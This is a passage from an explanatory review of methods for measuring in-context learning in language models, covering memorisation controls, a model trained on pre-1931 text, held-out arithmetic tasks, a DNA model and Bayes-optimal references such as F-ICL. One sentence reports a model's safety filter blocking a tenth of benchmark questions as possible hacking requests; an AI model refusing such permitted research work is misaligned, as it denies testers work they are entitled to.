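These rates are probably higher than they would be for a typical test, because the researchers chose datasets that they knew were in GPT-4's training data. Some matches may not come from memory. The highest rate was for WNLI, where the second sentence usually restates part of the first. After "Pete envies Martin although he is very successful", the missing sentence was "Pete is very successful." A few examples could teach a model to write such sentences, so the experiment needs a comparison with newly written items of the same kind.

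Random labels do not remove the effect of memorisation, because the inputs stay in the prompt. But memorisation then raises both S_random and S(k), so subtracting S_random from S(k) should keep most of that effect out of the estimate of task learning. Swapping words goes further by breaking up the text that the model might have memorised.

Another way to check whether a model could be recognising a task is to search training text for it. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) searched eight popular training corpora for phrases and ideas from the prompts and answers of a set of invented-language tasks. It found no direct copies, though a closed model may have trained on other text.

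### How well the learning generalises

In a study presented at ICLR 2026, de Wynter tested whether learning from examples carries over to new conditions. The study used nine tasks, such as checking whether a string has an even number of zeros or whether a path leads through a maze, and collected 1.89 million test predictions from each of four models. Prompts contained up to 100 examples, with or without an explanation of the task. Some test sets matched the examples, and others were increasingly different, for instance with longer strings.

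Accuracy generally improved with more examples. Even when de Wynter replaced the instruction with random words, accuracy eventually came close to that of ordinary prompts, so the models must have worked out the task from the examples. But accuracy fell as the test strings became less like the examples, and it differed by up to 31 points between tasks that similar simple machines can solve. De Wynter therefore called in-context learning a form of learning, "albeit not a robust one".

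That conclusion is less secure because the tasks test how well a model applies a rule as well as how well it learns one. In one task, the average string grew from 86 characters to 567, which makes it harder to process even for a model that knows the rule. If poor learning caused the decline, stating the rule in the prompt should have reduced it. The average decline was about the same with examples alone (a slope of −0.4) as with a description of the task (−0.5). It was steepest, at −1.4, when the prompt asked for reasoning in a fixed series of steps.

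Answer format also distorts the learning curves. On one maze task, average accuracy rose from 9% with two examples and no instruction to 77% with a hundred examples. Guessing between yes and no would give 50%, but the study counted answers in the wrong format as errors, so much of the rise could come from learning the answer format. De Wynter also reports that older machine-learning methods beat the models' average on half the tasks, but those methods were trained on 2,000 examples.

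De Wynter's random-label control can't separate recognition from learning either, because it randomised the labels of the test questions as well as the examples. Even a model that recognised the task perfectly would score at chance.

Many of the tasks are textbook computer science problems, which the models had probably seen in training. Gupta, Sanders and Solar-Lezama (2025) instead drew artificial languages at random in *Randomly Sampled Language Reasoning Problems Elucidate Limitations of In-Context Learning*, so a model is much less likely to know the rule already. They also found limitations in in-context learning.

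The models de Wynter tested are also old. GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Mixtral 8x7B and Phi-3.5 all date from 2023 or 2024. De Wynter left out reasoning models, the kind that now leads most benchmarks, because testers can't control their built-in reasoning. De Wynter expects them to score higher but still to struggle with complex tasks and unfamiliar test data. The study is good evidence that the older models apply rules unevenly when they answer in a single call, but weaker evidence about how well they learn rules.

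### Adapting the controls to reasoning models

Fang and colleagues did not test large reasoning models either. The closest test here, *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026), used models of up to 32 billion parameters that answer questions about pictures. Given 16 examples instead of none, the models assigned much higher probabilities to the right answers for pictures that contradicted what they had learned in training, while the probabilities for ordinary pictures hardly changed. The researchers also compared the models with reasoning switched on and off but allowed only 1,024 tokens for reasoning, so the comparison is weak evidence about frontier models that reason at length.

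A reasoning model may detect that the labels in a control prompt are wrong and ignore them. To reduce this problem, the tester can add the same sentence to every prompt, saying that the labels follow a rule that may differ from their usual meaning. A reasoning model may also solve a reversible code from the test question alone, so a zero-shot run for each code is essential. It may also use thousands of tokens on an irreversible code, which has no solution, so equal reasoning limits matter here too.

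The method used with the two codes also works on a task whose rule is new. In the version of gluv with ten extra amounts, the tester can draw the amounts once and keep them consistent throughout a prompt, or redraw them for every example. The answers look alike in both prompts, but a model can learn the amounts only from the consistent one. The tester marks the test questions using the consistent prompt's amounts in both cases. A model that only recognises gluv as a kind of addition should score about 40% with either prompt, while one that learns the amounts should reach about 70% only with the consistent prompt.

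## Testing models whose training data is known

Control prompts can show that a gain depends on the examples, but the tester still has to guess what the model had already learned in training. Some researchers avoid this guesswork by training a model on material they have chosen, then testing it on something the material leaves out.

### A model trained on text from before 1931

The largest experiment of this kind with ordinary text used talkie, a 13-billion-parameter language model. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026, *Introducing talkie*) trained it on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and case law. They chose that cutoff because works that old are in the public domain in the United States. Electronic computers did not exist then, so the text should contain no programming, and Python should be new to the model.

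Levine and colleagues gave the HumanEval programming problems to "vintage" models of several sizes, all trained on the old text. They paired each one with a modern model of the same architecture trained on web text, which includes code. Every prompt contained randomly chosen Python functions as examples. The score was pass@100, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in 100 attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of solving it is

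pass@100 = 1 − (1 − p)^100

Under pass@100, a model that solves a problem in 1% of attempts has a 63% chance of getting credit for it, and one that solves it in 0.1% of attempts has a 10% chance. The measure can therefore detect very weak ability, where a single attempt per problem would usually give a score of zero. But a pass@100 of 10% could come from a model that reliably solves a tenth of the problems, or from one that solves every problem once in a thousand attempts.

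The vintage models scored far below the modern ones and improved slowly but steadily with scale. Every correct program was either one simple line, such as adding two inputs, or a small change to a program in the prompt.

In the most interesting case, the prompt included a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and the task was to write the function that decodes it. The model copied the encoding line and changed a plus sign to a minus. Levine and colleagues think this suggests that the model understands inverse functions. It may, but over a hundred attempts the model could also have succeeded by chance. The line contains four arithmetic operators. Suppose the model copied the line in every attempt and, in ten of them, changed one operator at random to one of three others. It would have a 58% chance of making the right change at least once. The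 number of successful attempts would help to settle this, but Levine and colleagues don't report it.

People used letter-shifting ciphers long before 1931, so the model may have already known that decoding means shifting back, and needed the examples only to see how to write that in Python. Levine and colleagues also report no run without example functions. The cipher problem itself contained a complete Python function, so the zero-shot score might not have been zero.

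Some later text got past the filter as well. An earlier 7-billion-parameter version of talkie named Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and listed New Deal laws. The 13-billion version can also give some facts about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Old books can carry modern introductions or footnotes, and archives sometimes misdate modern documents. These leaks would mostly add historical facts, but a misdated programming manual could get in the same way, so a tester should search the training text for code before calling Python new to the model.

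Average predictability is a weaker check. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) reports that talkie averages 1.14 bits per byte on text from before its cutoff and 1.61 on text from after it. A jump this large suggests that most later text stayed out of the training data, but a few documents could still have leaked in. Llama 3.1, which has a 2023 cutoff, shows a jump of about the same proportion.

Anyone repeating the experiment should use talkie's base version. Levine and colleagues made the chat version by having Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge its replies and then training it on conversations with Claude Opus 4.6, and both steps could have taught it modern habits or knowledge.

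The comparison with modern models has a different weakness: the two kinds of training text differ in more than their dates. Levine and colleagues had to use text scanned from printed pages, which is full of transcription errors. In their controlled tests, with the same amount of computation, models trained on the output of conventional scanning software reached only 30% of the performance of models trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple cleaning raised this to about 70%. Talkie also did worse on knowledge tests than its "modern twin" with the same amount of computation, and removing questions that would make no sense in 1930 only halved the gap. The difference in Python scores therefore reflects exposure to code, cleaner text and a different range of subjects. A model trained on web text with all the code removed would make a better comparison.

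Levine and colleagues planned to release a GPT-3-level vintage model in the summer of 2026, and estimated that they could collect over a trillion tokens of old text for an even larger one. No larger successor appears to have come out. In September 2026, *Time Machine Experiments* (Varnum et al.) still described talkie as one of the largest models of its kind. More capable vintage models would allow harder tests, such as whether one with a 1911 cutoff could derive general relativity, but so far the Python results show only the beginnings of an ability.

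### Arithmetic with one number held out

A researcher can control a model's exposure much more tightly by training it on a short list of tasks. Shinto, Takeshita and colleagues (2025), in *To What Extent Can In-Context Learning Solve Unseen Tasks?*, used the rule

z = ax + by

where a and b are whole numbers from 0 to 9, so there are 100 possible tasks. Each prompt gave several examples of x, y and z that shared the same a and b, then asked for z with a new x and y. The model had to work out a and b from the examples, which normally takes at least two. Shinto and colleagues started from ByT5, an existing language model with 580 million parameters, and replaced every digit with an arbitrary symbol so that the model couldn't use arithmetic it already knew.

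They trained it on three different lists of tasks and always tested it on tasks with a = 5.

| Tasks in training | No examples (%) | Two examples (%) | Four examples (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 0.2 | 93.6 | 97.9 |
| The 90 in which a is not 5 | 0.0 | 47.3 | 82.5 |
| The 81 in which neither a nor b is 5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 6.6 |

Shinto and colleagues trained a separate model for each number of examples, so no row is the learning curve of a single model. But the last column shows how much the training list matters. None of the test tasks appeared in the second or third list, so a tester who checked only for exact matches would call them new for both. The model trained on the second list had learned to multiply y by five and could mostly do the same with x, while the model trained on the third list had no practice at multiplying by five and almost always failed.

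The third list was also shorter, but its length explains little of the drop, because a model trained on only 56 tasks, some with b = 5, reached 56.9%.

Confusing the new tasks with old ones did not cause the model's failure. Shinto and colleagues trained a simple classifier to identify a and b from the model's internal state. With four examples in the prompt, the classifier was right 99.3% of the time across all 100 tasks, even for the model that had never trained with a five. But the classifier was trained on labelled cases of every task, so this shows only that the information was present in the model. They suspect that the model failed to turn that information into the right output.

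An earlier paper, *Re-examining learning linear functions in context* (2024), found a similar limit in small models trained from scratch on linear functions. Their performance fell substantially once the function's values went beyond a boundary that depended on the training data. The paper concluded that the models relied on similar sequences from training and had not learned the general idea of a linear function.

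### Rules for a model trained on DNA

Some models succeed on tasks outside their training. In *Genomic Next-Token Predictors are In-Context Learners*, Breslow, Mishra and colleagues (2025) tested Evo2, a family of models trained mainly to predict the next letter in DNA sequences. They wrote 100 rules for changing a string of eight bits, such as reversing it or flipping every bit. In each prompt, two randomly chosen DNA letters stood for 0 and 1. They also tested Qwen3, a family of ordinary language models, on the same rules, with two random digits in place of the letters.

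In both families, accuracy rose by roughly the same number of points each time the number of examples doubled. With 128 examples, the two larger Evo2 models scored above 40% and the largest Qwen3 model scored nearly 35%. Always giving the most common answer in the prompt was less accurate and did not improve with more examples.

That baseline doesn't account for another shortcut, copying the answer from a similar string. There are only 256 strings of eight bits, so a prompt with 128 examples contains, on average, four of the eight strings that differ from the test string in one place. If a rule depends on only two of the bits, six of those eight have the same answer as the test string. Part of the rise in accuracy could therefore come from having more near matches to copy.

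Copying would never work for the rule that flips every bit, because every string has a different answer. The largest Evo2 model got that rule right in five of eight attempts, and the largest Qwen3 model got it right in none. Eight attempts is a small sample, but this result is better evidence than Evo2's average score that Evo2 can learn a rule from examples.

Breslow and colleagues treat their results as proof that Evo2 can learn in context, but not as a ranking of Evo2 against Qwen3, because Qwen3's scores depend on how the prompt is written. Qwen3's base models easily learn to repeat a string when arrows and line breaks mark out the examples, but in the bare format the largest one succeeded only once in eight attempts. When the prompts used actual 0s and 1s, Qwen3 scored much higher, which Breslow and colleagues attribute to bit strings in its training data.

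Even for Evo2, the tasks had some relation to its training. It did worse than Qwen3 on rules that shift the bits by one place. Breslow and colleagues suggest this may be because one-letter shifts damage genes so badly that they are extremely rare in DNA.

### Why the training mix affects every gain

Riechers and colleagues worked out exactly how a gain depends on the training mix when the test task is one of those in training. Suppose the training data comes from several sources, and source c supplies a share Q(c) of it. After a context w, a model that has learned the mix perfectly gives the next symbol x the probability

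p(x | w) = Σ Q(c) Q_c(wx) / Σ Q(c) Q_c(w)

Here Q_c(w) is the probability that source c produces w, and both sums run over all the sources. Even if the tester takes the context from a single source, the model's prediction depends on all of them, because the model is not given the source.

Riechers and colleagues illustrate this with coins. They train a model on sequences of flips, where each sequence comes from one coin drawn from a bag of coins with different biases. They then test the model on a fair coin. The expected loss cannot fall below one bit per flip, because the coin is fair. The table shows the expected loss for three bags, assuming perfect training.

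| Coins in training | Loss before any flips | After one flip | After very many flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| All fair | 1.00 bit | 1.00 bit | 1.00 bit |
| Equal numbers with a 25%, 50% and 75% chance of heads | 1.00 bit | 1.02 bits | 1.00 bit |
| 90% with a 75% chance of heads, 10% fair | 1.16 bits | 1.15 bits | 1.00 bit |

The model trained only on fair coins has nothing to learn. After the first flip, the model trained on the second bag gives more weight to the coin being biased, so its loss rises before it falls again. The model trained mostly on biased coins gains the most, 0.16 bits, because its training was the most misleading about this coin.

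The mix also affects the shape of the learning curve. When the bag holds only a few kinds of coin, the avoidable loss on a fair coin eventually shrinks exponentially. As the number of kinds grows, the avoidable loss averaged over all the coins approaches 1/(2n) nats after n flips, so it halves each time the number of flips doubles. Models that Riechers and colleagues trained on such sequences closely followed the predicted curves.

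Their proof does not cover tasks from outside the training mix, but no test on any task can measure a gain free of all prior knowledge, because that gain is not a defined quantity. A model's ability to use examples comes from training. So do its expectations about which rules are likely, and these affect how many examples it needs. Without training there would be no gain to measure, and different training would produce a different gain.

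A gain relative to a stated exposure, E, is defined:

G(k | E) = S(k | E) − S(0 | E)

For Shinto and colleagues' arithmetic test, G(4 | E) is 97.7, 82.5 or 6.6 points, depending on which list of tasks E refers to, and none of these is the model's "true" gain.

Nobody outside the developer can describe all of E for a frontier model, but a tester can often state the part that matters most. For the version of gluv with random extra amounts, the tester could state that the model's training had covered ordinary addition and look-up tables, but that the tester drew the amounts after training ended. This is more informative than calling the task "novel", and other people can check it.

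### Giving every model the same practice

Comparing two models is harder because each has had different exposure to the task. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) studied the growing practice of using knowledge about a test when training a model, which they call training on the test task. It doesn't involve training on the test questions, and they don't consider it malpractice, but it leaves some models better prepared than others. To correct for this, they fine-tune every model on the same task data before testing it.

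They tested the correction on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Before the correction, newer models seemed to score higher than older ones trained with the same amount of computation. Afterward, both followed the same trend, which suggests that much of the newer models' apparent advantage came from better preparation for this kind of test. High scores had also seemed to appear only in large models, but after the correction, accuracy began to rise at much smaller sizes.

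Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, applied the same idea to 61 models and 24 benchmarks. They measured how well the benchmarks agreed using Kendall's tau, which is the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average tau rose from 0.52 to 0.76 after fine-tuning. If there are no ties, two benchmarks agreed on average on about 76% of model pairs before fine-tuning and 88% after it.

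Fine-tuning needs training data for each benchmark, which doesn't always exist. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) describes a version that uses reinforcement learning at test time and needs no such data. This version made the rankings on two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K and MathQA, more consistent.

Shared practice mainly evens out familiarity with the format and with the narrow skills that the practice data can teach. It does not equalize the models' total exposure, because some may have seen many more similar questions in pretraining than others. The correction works best when there is enough shared data to bring every model close to the point where more practice no longer helps.

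This correction can't be used to measure how models learn a task they haven't seen before. Suppose a tester fine-tunes models A and B on a thousand gluv problems that all use the same ten extra amounts. Both models would learn the amounts, score close to 100% with no examples in the prompt, and gain almost nothing from sixteen examples. Their scores would measure how well they do gluv after training, not how quickly they learn it from a prompt.

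A compromise is to fine-tune both models on other invented operations, each with its own random amounts, and then test them on gluv. This makes the models similarly familiar with the format while still requiring them to learn the gluv amounts from the prompt. But it also trains them to learn such operations from examples, a form of meta-learning, and the choice of practice tasks could strongly affect the result. In the arithmetic experiment, including tasks with b = 5 made the difference between 82.5% and 6.6%. The tester should therefore publish the practice tasks as part of E.

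Both versions require the model's weights or a fine-tuning service from its developer. If neither is available, the tester can put the same practice problems from other operations at the start of every prompt, including the prompt for S(0). This is a weaker correction, since a few dozen problems in a prompt may not make up for large differences in training.

### From small models to frontier ones

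Claude Opus 5 was trained on more than 10 trillion tokens of text, according to Anthropic's public summary of its training data, so talkie's 260 billion tokens are less than 3% of that. Current frontier models have also had extensive reinforcement learning, and they reason at length before answering. The scores of small transparent models are therefore weak evidence of how frontier models would score on the same tasks.

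Evidence that something is possible carries over better to frontier models. Evo2's results show that a model can acquire in-context learning without training on human language, and this holds whatever larger models can do. Riechers and colleagues' result for well-trained models does not depend on size or architecture, although frontier models may be far from perfectly trained on many tasks.

Failures are much harder to generalise. Shinto and colleagues' model failed to multiply by five after training on only 81 closely related tasks, and a model with broader training might have succeeded. Breslow and colleagues argue that models trained directly on a narrow family of functions differ fundamentally from large models that acquire in-context learning from varied data, and that the large models generalise much more broadly. The vintage models provide a trend across several sizes, but their Python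 scores are so low that extending it to frontier size would be guesswork.

Testers can use models with known training data to check the methods they apply to closed models. For example, they could give talkie, the vintage model, and its modern twin the same Python examples on very simple problems, then repeat the test with each function's description attached to another function's code. The modern twin should keep most of its gain from the examples because it already knows some Python. Talkie should lose much more because it has to learn from the examples what each piece of code does. If the results don't distinguish the two models, testers have little reason to trust this control on a frontier model whose training data outsiders haven't seen.

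## Comparing a model with an ideal learner

A good control prompt can show that a gain came from the examples, but not whether the gain was large relative to what those examples could teach. When gluv had random extra amounts, the model scored 70%. A perfect learner would have done no better, apart from lucky guesses, because the sixteen examples never showed the amounts for three of the ten digits. If the examples had covered all ten, the same score would mean that the model had missed half of what there was to learn.

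The best yardstick is a learner that gets as much as possible out of the same examples. A Bayes-optimal learner is the predictor with the lowest expected loss, given a stated prior over possible tasks. The prior lists the rules that might be true, with a probability for each. The learner updates those probabilities after every example and averages the predictions of all the rules:

p(y | x, examples) = Σ over rules p(rule | examples) × p(y | x, rule)

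*In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) explains why this predictor has the best possible average performance over many tasks drawn from the stated prior, and calls a trained model's shortfall the "Bayes gap". On a single task, another learner can do better by making a lucky guess.

### Eight possible rules

Suppose a tester picks one of eight equally likely rules, and each example rules out half of those still possible. The uncertainty is log₂ of the number of rules left, so it starts at 3 bits and falls to 2, 1 and 0. The ideal learner therefore needs three examples, and a model that needs five has a ratio of 5/3, or about 1.67. An example on which all eight rules agree would not reduce the uncertainty, even for the ideal learner.

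The ideal count depends on the prior. Suppose the learner initially gives one rule a probability of 65% and the other seven 5% each. The table shows the probability the learner gives to the right rule. In the last column, the favoured rule is wrong but fits the first two examples and fails only on the third.

| Examples | All rules equally likely | Favoured rule is right | Another rule is right |
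|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.5% | 65% | 5% |
| 1 | 25% | 81% | 6% |
| 2 | 50% | 93% | 7% |
| 3 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

If the tester requires 90% confidence in the right rule, the ideal learner needs three examples when it starts with equal probabilities for all the rules, but two when it starts out favouring the right one. The ratio for the model that needed five examples therefore rises from about 1.7 to 2.5, although the model's behavior hasn't changed. If the right rule only has to be the most probable one, an ideal learner that starts out favouring it needs no examples, and the ratio is undefined.

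A different prior could also explain why the model needed five examples. An ideal learner that considered 32 rules equally likely would need five, because log₂ 32 = 5. The ratio of 1.67 could therefore mean that the model used the evidence poorly, or that it used the evidence perfectly but had more possibilities to rule out.

In practice the prior can matter far more than this. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) compared ideal predictors on the same sequences. One that already had the list of possible patterns came close to its best performance after about 100 symbols. Another had to estimate the pattern from the sequence itself and needed about 10,000 symbols to do comparably well.

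A tester can also change a model's prior by accident. In *Variable names provide priors* (2026), adding meaningful variable names to tables of numbers improved language models' predictions, mostly when there were few examples. As examples accumulated, the predictions depended more on them and less on the names.

### Transformers learning functions

A researcher can calculate an ideal learning curve only if they know the distribution that the tasks come from. In *Technical Debt in In-Context Learning*, Joo and Klabjan (2025) therefore trained small transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, on functions they generated themselves. Each function was a sum of sine and cosine waves, with a random number of frequencies from 1 to 10 and a random size for each wave. A prompt gave noisy points on one function, up to 50 in training and 100 in testing, and the transformer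 had to predict the value at a new point. They trained a separate transformer for each of nine combinations of noise and signal strength.

The optimal method for this task is Bayesian model averaging. It fits ten curves to the points, one for each possible number of frequencies, and averages their predictions, giving more weight to the more probable curves. Joo and Klabjan compared the transformer with this method using

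performance ratio = N_model(r) / N_best(r)

where N(r) is the sample complexity at a required level of error, r. They set r at levels that the transformer itself had reached, from its worst to its best.

For the easiest 30% of these levels, the transformer needed at most 10% more examples than the optimal method. It needed about 20% more at the 70th percentile and 45% more at the 99th. Joo and Klabjan also compared the transformer with standard statistical methods that pick a single number of frequencies. The transformer beat them all when examples were few, but at demanding levels of performance it failed in about a fifth of cases even with three times as many examples as the best method needed.

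They argue that the growing inefficiency is inherent to in-context learning. Their argument splits the expected loss into three parts:

expected loss = noise + Bayes risk + excess risk

The Bayes risk is the error an ideal learner still makes, apart from noise that no learner can predict, and it shrinks as examples accumulate. The excess risk is the error the transformer adds to that. In the experiments, it levelled off after a few examples instead of shrinking towards zero. To reach a total error of q, the transformer therefore needs enough examples to bring the Bayes risk down to q minus its excess risk. For example, if the Bayes risk after t examples were 1/t and the excess risk were always 0.01, the ideal learner would reach an error of 0.02 after 50 examples and the transformer after 100.

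| Required error, q | Examples for the ideal learner | Examples for the transformer | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.11 | 10 | 10 | 1.0 |
| 0.05 | 20 | 25 | 1.25 |
| 0.02 | 50 | 100 | 2.0 |
| 0.01 | 100 | Never reaches it | – |

A small, constant flaw hardly matters at first but eventually limits performance. Joo and Klabjan prove that their lower bound on the number of extra examples keeps growing as the requirement tightens, unless the excess risk is smaller than what the ideal learner would gain from one more example, or later examples are almost as informative as earlier ones. Both exceptions are unlikely in long prompts, where each new example usually adds little.

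The proof assumes that the excess risk never falls below some fixed positive amount, and that the test tasks come from the same distribution as the training tasks. Joo and Klabjan support the first assumption with further experiments, in which larger transformers and longer training prompts reduced the excess risk but didn't eliminate it. This is reasonable evidence about the transformers they tested, but it doesn't show that every in-context learner must have such a minimum, so "inherent" is too strong.

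Much of the inefficiency also appeared on prompts longer than any in training. With 50 examples, the length of the longest prompts in training, the transformer had reached about the 60th percentile on average, where the ratio was still between 1.1 and 1.2. The transformers answered in a single step, whereas a frontier model that can write and run code could do Bayesian model averaging itself.

### An exact reference for language models

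General-purpose language models have no known distribution of tasks, so a tester has to choose one. Ozelim and Zenil (2026), in *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference*, built theirs from tiny computer programs, in a benchmark called F-ICL. Their programming language has five instructions: move left, move right, flip the current bit, start a loop and end a loop. They ran all 86 million valid programs of up to 13 instructions on a set of binary inputs and recorded the outputs. Their prior favours short programs: each extra instruction cuts a program's weight to roughly a sixth.

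With every program on record, the exact answer to a question is simple to state. Discard the programs that contradict the examples, and then

p(answer | examples) = weight of the remaining programs that give this answer / weight of all remaining programs

If one remaining program has a weight of 6 and outputs 01, and the other three each have a weight of 1 and output 10, the ideal learner gives 01 a probability of 6/9, or 67%.

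Ozelim and Zenil tested language models on two kinds of task. In induction, a model saw up to eight inputs with a hidden program's outputs and had to give the output for a new input. In continuation, it saw a program's output one symbol at a time and had to predict whether the next would be 0, 1 or the end of the output. They scored induction against a reference limited to programs of up to six instructions, but rescoring with the full set of programs barely changed the models' ranking.

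The main score measures how far a model's probabilities are from the exact ones. It uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, D, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 bit when they don't overlap at all. D_random is the divergence for someone pressing 0, 1 and "end" at random, and D_worst is the divergence for the worst possible predictor. The anchored score is

- ½ + ½ (D_random − D) / D_random, if D is at most D_random
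- ½ (D_worst − D) / (D_worst − D_random), if D is larger

The worst predictor scores 0, random typing scores ½ and the exact reference scores 1. In continuation, D_random is 0.19 bits, so a model with a divergence of 0.095 bits would score 0.75. The overall score is the average of the scores for the two kinds of task.

Ozelim and Zenil tested 105 configurations, counting the same model separately when they ran it at different compression levels or through different services. They could read the probabilities in 81 configurations, which covered 46 distinct models. On the anchored score, 45 of the 46 models scored below random typing. Yet some models answered up to 92% correctly in induction after eight examples. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, for instance, answered 86% correctly but had an anchored score of only 0.33.

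### Right answers with the wrong probabilities

After eight examples, the reference gave the right answer an average probability of 99.9%, while the models gave it 58%. A model can choose correctly at 58%, because the right option only needs to have the highest probability, but its distribution is still far from the reference.

The two figures also cover different tests. The 92% is for induction with all eight examples, whereas the anchored score averages over every number of examples from zero upwards and gives half the weight to continuation. When Ozelim and Zenil counted only induction prompts with at least seven examples, 25 of the 81 configurations beat random typing, up from 1.

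In continuation, 89% of the divergence came from predicting when the output would end. Part of this was model error. Before the first symbol, when the output could not end, the median model gave "end" a probability of 44%, possibly because of chat training. But the reference was also wrong about endings. The researchers had chosen equal numbers of outputs of each length from three to eight symbols, so no output could end after one or two. The prior favours short outputs, and it gave "end" an average probability of 37% after one symbol and 82% after two.

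The reference is not an ideal learner for the questions in the test. It predicted the actual continuations worse than random typing did, with an average log-loss of 2.65 bits against 1.59, and 39 of 80 configurations predicted them better than the reference. Ozelim and Zenil say that a score below ½ does not mean a model predicts worse than chance. When they ignored endings and scored only the choice between 0 and 1, 69 of 80 configurations were still further from the reference than random typing was. But the order of the models was almost unrelated to the original one, with a rank correlation of 0.18. The main ranking largely reflects how models predict endings, so it shouldn't be used to decide which model learns best.

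F-ICL also counts how many examples are needed to solve a task. The reference solved 98% of the induction tasks by the fourth example, while the models averaged 62% after eight. Ozelim and Zenil report that a typical model uses about 2.5 times the minimum number of examples on tasks it solves. This overstates how directly they measured the ratio, which they derived from a median efficiency of 0.40. Their formula gives an efficiency of zero when a model never solves a task, and also when the reference needs no examples and the model needs one. They also kept only tasks that the reference could solve by the last example, which favours the reference. The 2.5 figure is not comparable with Joo and Klabjan's 1.45.

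Frontier models were tested at a disadvantage because their developers provide probabilities only with reasoning off or at a minimum, if at all. In July 2026, OpenAI was the only one of four leading developers that still provided them for its newest models. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, tested without probabilities and at low reasoning effort, was right on 99% of the final induction questions it answered. Its safety filter blocked a tenth of all the final questions as possible hacking requests, which lowered its overall score to 89%.

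### A different prior or poor updating

The main objection to F-ICL is that the models weren't given the prior. The prompt included the fact that "one fixed hidden program" had produced the examples, but not the five instructions, the preference for short programs, the limit of 13 instructions or how the researchers had selected the tasks. A model might reasonably have favored something more like a Python program. It could then update perfectly and still differ from the reference, like the learner with 32 possible rules.

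Ozelim and Zenil accept this point. They write that a gap from the reference "cannot be read as irrationality" because it reflects both how the model updates and its default prior. They propose a control that discloses the prior to the model. It would compare three prompts: the original, one that fully describes the machine, the prior and the limits, and one that also explains how they selected the tasks. They had not yet run this control.

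If disclosure closed most of the gap, the original prompt had left the models with a different prior from the ideal learner's. If the gap remained, poor updating would be only one possible explanation, because no model can work through 86 million programs in a short answer. A tester can avoid this difficulty with a smaller problem, where the prompt lists the eight rules and their probabilities and the calculation is trivial. If a model needs five examples without the list but three with it, it was probably considering too many rules. If it still needs five with the list, it is not making full use of the evidence.

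Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, ran a similar control in another setting. They generated fictional worlds with invented protein classes and laboratory tests, and gave models the prior and the probability of each test result. Without reasoning, the models generally broke the rules of Bayesian updating. Modern reasoning models calculated the exact probabilities and stayed consistent over more than ten results. With code, they also came close in cases that have no exact formula. F-ICL read its probabilities with reasoning off or minimised, so the gap it found may be weak evidence of how well the same models update when they can reason. However, applying probabilities given in a prompt is easier than working out which rules are plausible.

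Training can also supply the prior. In *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection*, Dalal, Misra and Parekh (2026) trained a transformer with 2.8 million parameters to tell whether a hidden mapping between symbols came from a structured family or an unstructured one. Its uncertainty matched the ideal learner's to within 0.01 bits. The gap was about 55 times as large for frontier models, which had no such training. The researchers call that comparison directional because they could see only the frontier models' five most probable options and took few samples. But the small transformer failed completely on a related task that required arithmetic with symbols whose meanings changed from one prompt to the next.

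### Checks that need no stated prior

Some tests of updating work whatever the learner's prior is. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, used the martingale property, which says that a Bayesian learner can't expect its own prediction to move in a particular direction. Suppose a learner knows nothing about a coin's bias, sees one head and gives the next toss a 2/3 chance of heads. Another head would raise its prediction to 3/4, and a tail would lower it to 1/2. Weighted by the learner's own probabilities, the average is

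2/3 × 3/4 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 2/3

which is where it started. The language models of the time violated this property. The test applies when the order of the observations doesn't matter.

F-ICL allows a similar check. In a task without noise, an example never lowers the probability of the true rule, as in every column of the eight-rule table. A Bayesian learner can still lose a right answer that it reached through a wrong rule, but this should become rare as the examples rule out alternatives. The reference lost one solved task for every nine it gained. These losses all came within the first two examples, and it recovered every one. The models lost about one for every two they gained, and ended up wrong on 24% of the tasks that they had solved at some point. Ozelim and Zenil note that such reversals don't rule out every possible prior, but the reversals are stronger evidence of poor updating than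 the models' distance from the reference.

A model can also give the ideal prediction and then update badly. Someone who has seen one head in two tosses and someone who has seen twenty in forty should both predict heads with a probability of 50%. After one more head, the first should move to 60% and the second only to 51%. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, used this to measure how many observations a model's belief is worth. They gave nine open models, with 8 to 397 billion parameters, a record of coin tosses or a summary of the counts, followed by sixteen new tosses. If a is how strongly the final prediction depends on the old evidence, and S how strongly it depends on the m new tosses, then

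weight of the old evidence = m × a / S

For an ideal learner, 64 old tosses have a weight of 64 whether they are given as a record or as a summary. Across the nine models, the tosses had weights of 20 to 53 as a record and 9 to 151 as a summary, and the largest models were no closer to 64 than the smallest. When the models first wrote out the counts in a reasoning step, the weights were 58 to 67 in both forms. A tester who compared only the models' current predictions with the ideal would have missed these errors. The result is also a reason to test updating with reasoning on, provided the tester reports it as a separate condition.

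A tester with access to a model's internal states can examine its beliefs separately from how it uses them. In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) read small models' beliefs about a traveller's preferences from the models' internal states and put those beliefs into an exact decision rule. A model trained on the true choices recommended the ideal flight 69% of the time, and its internal beliefs contained more information than its recommendations used. Another model, trained to imitate an ideal learner, reached 84%, which was about as high as its beliefs allowed.

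### Fine-tuning on the same examples

Most practical tasks have no exact prior, so nobody can calculate the ideal score. A tester can instead fine-tune a copy of the model on the examples and compare it with the original, which sees them only in its prompt. Both have had the same pretraining. If the fine-tuned copy does better on new questions, the examples contained useful information that the original did not extract in context.

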